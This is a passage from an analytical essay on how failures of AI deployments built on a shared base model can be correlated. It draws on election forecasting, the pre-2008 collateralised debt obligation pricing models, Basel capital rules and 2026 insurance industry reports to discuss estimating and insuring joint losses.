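where σ² is the variance for one prediction. Increasing N shrinks only the first term. With k at 0.1, four years of predictions about 100 deployments are worth about 37 independent predictions, and four years of predictions about a million deployments are worth only 40.

Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who picks the right president 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who guesses at random. Distinguishing a forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% would take 2,588 years. Forecasts of severe AI failures are even harder to test, because every election produces a winner but a deployment may never fail severely.

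One check that doesn't require any observed failures is to simulate from the priors before using any data. Suppose an analyst centres the baseline log-odds of failure on −4.6, which corresponds to 1% a year, and gives it a standard deviation of 3 to be cautious. The simulations will show that this prior implies a 6% chance that a typical deployment fails in more than half of all years, which few people would accept if they saw it stated directly.

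A related check is to invent future data and refit the model. Gelman regretted not doing this in 2020, because a few months of simulated polls would have shown that *The Economist*'s forecast would become too certain. For AI, the analyst could invent ten years without a shock. If, before refitting, the shock probability π was equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year, refitting should lower its average only from 0.505% to about 0.48%. If the average falls to 0.01% instead, the software is probably treating 100 deployments over ten years as 1,000 independent trials.

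Smaller events can provide some evidence about larger ones. Morris and colleagues point out that analysts can estimate the chance of a tied election from the chance that the margin is within 10,000 votes. But they could find no such smaller event for a Trump win in California. They could estimate his chance of reaching 35% of the vote there, while any step from 35% to 50% would be speculative. Estimating the chance that an update breaks a hundred deployments from the chance that it breaks five requires a similarly speculative step.

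The analyst should therefore report results for a range of shock probabilities. The table shows these results for the 100 deployments, with each one's failure probability held at 1%.

| Shock probability (π) per year | Another deployment's chance of failing if one fails | Chance that all 100 fail in a year | Chance of ten years without a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.1% | 99% |
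| 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% | 95% |

A decade without a shock is likely in every row, so the record can't show which row is right. Experts can judge the second column more easily than π itself, but their answers are still opinions. If an organisation would make the same decision in all three rows, it doesn't need a better estimate of π. If it would buy a backup system in the last row but not in the first, its decision depends on the value of π, which nobody can currently test.

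## From shared failures to total losses

The harm from a joint failure depends on which deployments fail and how long they take to repair, as well as how many fail. One failed payments system may cost more than fifty failed chatbots, and a company that can repair five systems in a day may need weeks to repair a hundred. An analyst who wants to know whether a backup is worth its price therefore has to turn the count of failures into a distribution of losses. Wrong benchmark answers cause no losses, and there is no record of losses from severe joint failures, so the evidence for this step comes from service outages, loans and invented scenarios.

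### Adding up the harm

Insurers estimate how often losses occur separately from how large each one is. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, recommends the same split to companies that sell software subscriptions with usage caps. For AI deployments, the total harm in a year is

L = I₁s₁ + I₂s₂ + … + Iₙsₙ,

where Iᵢ is 1 if deployment i fails and 0 if it doesn't, and sᵢ is the harm its failure causes. A simulation of the hierarchical model already draws whether each deployment fails, so the analyst only has to add up the harm in each run instead of counting the failures.

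If each sᵢ is fixed, the average of L is the same however dependent the failures are. Dependence can change the average if repair capacity is limited, because deployments wait longer for repair when more of them fail at once. Suppose engineers can restore five deployments a day, and each one costs $1 million for every day it is down. Five failures cost $5 million. If all 100 deployments fail, the last five take 20 days to restore, and the total downtime is 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 deployment-days. That costs $1.05 billion, or 210 times as much for 20 times as many failures.

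In the example where each deployment has a 1% chance of failing and a common shock has a 0.1% chance of occurring, the average harm is then about $1.95 million a year, compared with $1 million if the failures were independent. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

Shared failures can also be easier to repair. If a provider can withdraw a faulty update within an hour, all 100 deployments may recover together. An estimate of severity therefore has to specify the cause as well as the number of systems affected.

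### One large user of a shared model

Analysts commonly use three measures to describe the tail of a loss distribution. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in no more than a stated share of years, such as one in 250. Expected shortfall, also called tail value at risk, is the average loss in that worst share of years. Probable maximum loss has no single definition, but insurers usually use it to mean either the loss at a stated frequency or the loss from a particular scenario.

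The next table applies these measures to two sets of 100 deployments with the same 1% failure rate and 0.1% common shock. In one set, every failure costs $2 million. In the other, one large user's failure costs $101 million and each of the other 99 failures costs $1 million.

| | Equal users | One large user |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Value at risk, one year in 250 | $8 million | $102 million |
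| Expected shortfall, worst year in 250 | $57 million | $127 million |
| Loss if all 100 fail | $200 million | $200 million |

With equal users, value at risk leaves out the common shock because it occurs only once in 1,000 years. Expected shortfall includes the shock, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the $57 million.

In the set with one large user, that user's deployment fails in all of the worst years and causes 79% of the harm in them. Moving it to an unrelated base model would lower the expected shortfall only to $103 million, because each of its failures would still cost $101 million. A backup for the deployment would help more. A regulator who counted failures would see no difference between the two sets.

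### How banks priced layers of loans

Before 2008, banks sold pools of loans in layers, as securities called collateralised debt obligations. Investors in the lowest layer bore the first losses, and those in the highest lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted. To price a layer, analysts estimated each loan's chance of default and chose a latent correlation ρ. They then used the one-factor Gaussian model to calculate the chance of every possible number of defaults, and from that the layer's expected loss.

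A single ρ could not fit all the layers. The 100-deployment example shows why. Suppose the true cause of large losses is a common shock with a probability of 0.1%, and an analyst looks for the ρ that makes the Gaussian model give the right answer for each layer. In a very large pool, the results are:

| Share of the pool that fails | True chance | ρ needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 0.10% | 0.14 |
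| At least 50% | 0.10% | 0.57 |
| At least 90% | 0.10% | 0.84 |

An analyst who chose 0.14 because it fitted the lowest layer would conclude that the highest layer was practically free of risk. Traders also found that a correlation that reproduced the market price of one layer gave the wrong prices for others, so they quoted a different correlation for each. The formula was a convenient way to quote prices, but the need for different correlations was a sign that the model had the wrong shape. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) uses the Gaussian copula as its main example of the drawbacks of actuarial models in credit markets.

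### What went wrong in 2007 and 2008

A pricing model of this kind can fail because its default rates are too low or because it understates how much the loans depend on each other. Waldmann's *Find the Mistake* gives an example that helps separate the two errors. A pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its tenth layer pays nothing if ten or more default. If the defaults are independent, ten or more default 2.8% of the time. The table shows what happens if the default rate is really 6%, if the loans have a latent correlation of 0.2, or both.

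| Chance that the tenth layer fails | Default rate 5% | Default rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent loans | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Latent correlation of 0.2 | 16% | 21% |

The wrong correlation does more damage here than the wrong default rate. But banks also combined layers from many pools and divided them again. If 100 of these tenth layers form a new pool, and everything is independent, the new pool's tenth layer fails only 0.05% of the time. Raising the mortgage default rate from 5% to 6% increases that to 25%, with no change in the correlation.

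Coval, Jurek and Stafford reached the same conclusion about real securities. Most could have earned their high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risks and correlations, and dividing a pool into layers amplified any error in those estimates. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) put more of the blame on dependence, arguing that the agencies relied too heavily on models that ignored how economy-wide conditions could make loans default together. Since issuers used the same structures and models, one mistake affected many securities.

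The default rates were also doubtful, because lenders were offering new kinds of mortgage with little history. *Actuaries slam mortgage risk models* reports that David Ingram of the reinsurance broker Willis Re called the crisis "a one-in-one event", because banks had tried packaging such loans once and it had failed immediately.

The two errors are hard to separate in the historical record. A national fall in house prices raises every borrower's chance of default, so a single crisis cannot show whether the average default rate was wrong or the year was unusually bad. A better formula alone would not have prevented the crisis. Donnelly and Embrechts's list of causes includes lenders that sold their loans instead of keeping them, and banks that did not hold the riskiest layers themselves.

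### The formula in bank regulation

Despite this history, the one-factor formula is still part of the Basel rules, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Under one approach, a bank estimates each borrower's default probability itself, but regulators set the correlation. For most company loans, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.24 and is lower for riskier borrowers. The formula then calculates the share of loans that would default in a year so bad that it occurs once in 1,000 years:

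Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × 3.09) / √(1 − ρ)).

For loans with a 1% default rate, the rules set ρ at about 0.19, and the formula gives 14%. With ρ at 0.454, as in the 100-deployment example, the formula would give 37%.

Fixing the correlation prevents banks from choosing a low one to reduce the capital they must hold. A regulator could also fix the correlation for AI deployments, but would have much less evidence to base it on than the decades of default records that banks have. The formula also assumes that no single loan is large enough to matter, so it would miss the danger in the example with one large user.

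### How insurers treat accumulation in 2026

Insurers call it accumulation when one event can trigger many policies at once. A property insurer can limit accumulation by selling policies in different regions and industries. In a report summarised by Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla argue that this doesn't work for AI because companies in unrelated sectors may use functionally identical systems.

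*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, first dated May 2026, compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They advertised cover in 53% of those and excluded it in 20%. The other 27% were "silent", meaning the policy neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded the loss. The figures come from public materials such as product pages and filings, not signed contracts, so they probably overstate what insurers would pay.

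None of the 26 products covered losses that accumulate across many customers when one base model fails. Advertised cover also bore little relation to what had gone wrong so far. Seven products covered model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), but a companion study of 3,054 reported incidents found none caused by it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

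*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 proposal for an AI insurance system, reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March. An insurer can't calculate its accumulation if it doesn't know which policies would pay. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that confirmed AI claims also understate the true exposure, because some losses appear under cyber, directors' or general liability policies.

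To control accumulation, insurers that do offer explicit cover may exclude events such as large outages at model providers, and they usually cap each policy at only tens of millions of dollars, according to the proposal. This protects the insurer but leaves customers without cover for the common shocks that account for most of the extreme losses. The proposal argues that companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared incident data, agreed on technical standards and built models of AI catastrophes. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI liability insurance and would benefit from such a market.

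The broker Aon warned in November 2026 that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses for insurers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Gallagher Re, another broker, has said that accumulation from flaws in widely used models is difficult to estimate with existing methods (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

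### Estimates from scenarios

When insurers have no record of large losses, they can start from a specific event and work out its cost. Under the July proposal, risk modellers would define AI disasters precisely, then estimate their probable maximum loss and the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years, as insurers already do for cloud outages.

Suppose a base model becomes unavailable for 12 hours. It has 10,000 business customers, 40% of them have no working backup, and each of those loses $20,000 an hour. The total loss is

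10,000 × 40% × $20,000 × 12 = $960 million.

If only 10% lacked a backup, the loss would be $240 million. This simple calculation shows which facts an insurer needs to collect. It may still overstate how well backups work, because thousands of customers switching to the same second provider on one morning could overload it.

A November 2025 outage at a major technology provider gives some idea of the scale. It caused an estimated $5–15 billion in losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The upper estimate was three times the lower one, even though the outage had already happened.

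AI providers may also have more outages than cloud companies. According to the proposal, the largest cloud companies have a proven record of staying online, while the providers of base models do not. However, also according to the proposal, most application developers keep a backup with another provider and providers often repair flaws quickly, both of which would reduce losses.

Attacks on software suppliers resemble hidden flaws in a model more closely than outages do. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software, and customers who installed the updates didn't notice the code for months. *The Insurability Frontier* treats this attack as the nearest precedent for the failure of a base model.

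These comparisons can help estimate the size of a loss, but they are much less useful for estimating its probability. We can't tell from attackers' success against one kind of software how often a base model will contain a dangerous hidden flaw. An insurer that estimates such a scenario will occur once in 250 years is still relying on judgement.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

*The Insurability Frontier* tests the failure of a shared base model against six conditions for insurance. It finds that the event is random enough, customers have little influence over it, and insurers can partly assess its probability. But the losses are not independent and have no clear maximum, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover them.

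The objection about the maximum loss seems the weakest of these, because an insurer can limit its exposure by capping the payout on each policy and the number of policies it sells. Affordability is a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 100 deployments for $10 million each, and each deployment has a 1% chance of failing in a year. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, $50 million is enough to pay every claim in all but about one year in 1,900. If a common shock can make all 100 fail, the insurer needs $1 billion to be sure of paying.

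Investors who provide that money expect a return. With a return of 5% a year on everything beyond the expected claims, the premium per policy is about $120,000 if failures are independent and $595,000 if the insurer has to be ready for the shock. The second premium is almost five times the first, even though each customer's own risk is the same in both cases.

In this example, a better estimate of the shock's probability would hardly change the premium once the insurer had decided to hold the full $1 billion. The estimate matters more for deciding whether to hold that much. An insurer could also lower the premium by using the same money to back hurricane and earthquake policies, since those losses would rarely coincide with an AI failure.

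The July proposal is more optimistic and cites nuclear power as a precedent. By the 1970s, insurers were rating the risk of nuclear incidents very accurately from little data, partly because they employed engineers to inspect the plants. The proposal would have AI insurers use performance tests in a similar way. But reactors change slowly and inspectors can examine all of them, whereas AI developers often replace their models and seldom let outsiders examine them in detail. Performance tests also reveal little about joint failures, so the proposal adds a separate charge for accumulation.

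The two sides disagree less about the largest losses. *The Insurability Frontier* uses an argument by Kevin Kalinich of Aon to show why correlated losses are so hard to price, and Kalinich also co-wrote the July proposal. Both works consider catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. *The Insurability Frontier* points out that there is no agreed trigger for an AI bond. An outage would be an easy trigger to verify, but it might not match policyholders' losses.

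Both also consider government support. In American nuclear insurance, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry shares about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A similar system for AI could pay for a catastrophe even if no one had calculated its probability accurately, but taxpayers would then bear much of the uncertainty.

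Future losses may settle part of the argument. *The Insurability Frontier* says its view would be wrong if a major provider failed and caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports an expectation that existing insurance products will absorb a few large AI losses before separate AI insurance becomes established.

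### What insured losses leave out

An insured loss is often much smaller than the harm an event causes. Cyber policies commonly exclude the first hours of an interruption. If they excluded the first eight hours of the 12-hour outage above, insurers would be liable for at most $320 million of the $960 million. Policy limits and other exclusions could reduce that further, and customers with no insurance would receive nothing.

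According to the July proposal, databases of AI incidents include diffuse harms to society that nobody can insure because nobody can sue over them. If many newspapers used the same faulty model and misinformed their readers, perhaps no reader would have a loss large enough or clear enough to take to court, and an estimate based on claims would then put the harm at zero.

The reaction to a disaster can also cost more than the disaster. The proposal estimates that the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money. Direct loss of life and property accounted for only $56 billion of that, and much of the rest came from fear and changed behaviour. Insurers also withdrew cover for terrorism, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects until the government intervened. The proposal describes an AI disaster that does about $100 billion in direct damage but, through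 similar reactions, could cost the American economy several trillion dollars. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, points out that this is a scenario and not a forecast.

Private insurers could not pay for the largest events. According to the proposal, catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the market but not exceed its capacity. It estimates that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone, and an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic could do comparable harm. The proposal acknowledges that no institution can insure against human extinction.

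A single loss figure can obscure the risk from events on this scale. If an analyst assigns one scenario a cost of $10 trillion and a probability of 0.01% a year, the scenario adds $1 billion to the average annual loss, but both the cost and the probability are largely guesses. Reporting the probability of such an event separately, with a description of the harm, lets readers judge the risk without first agreeing on a dollar value for the harm.
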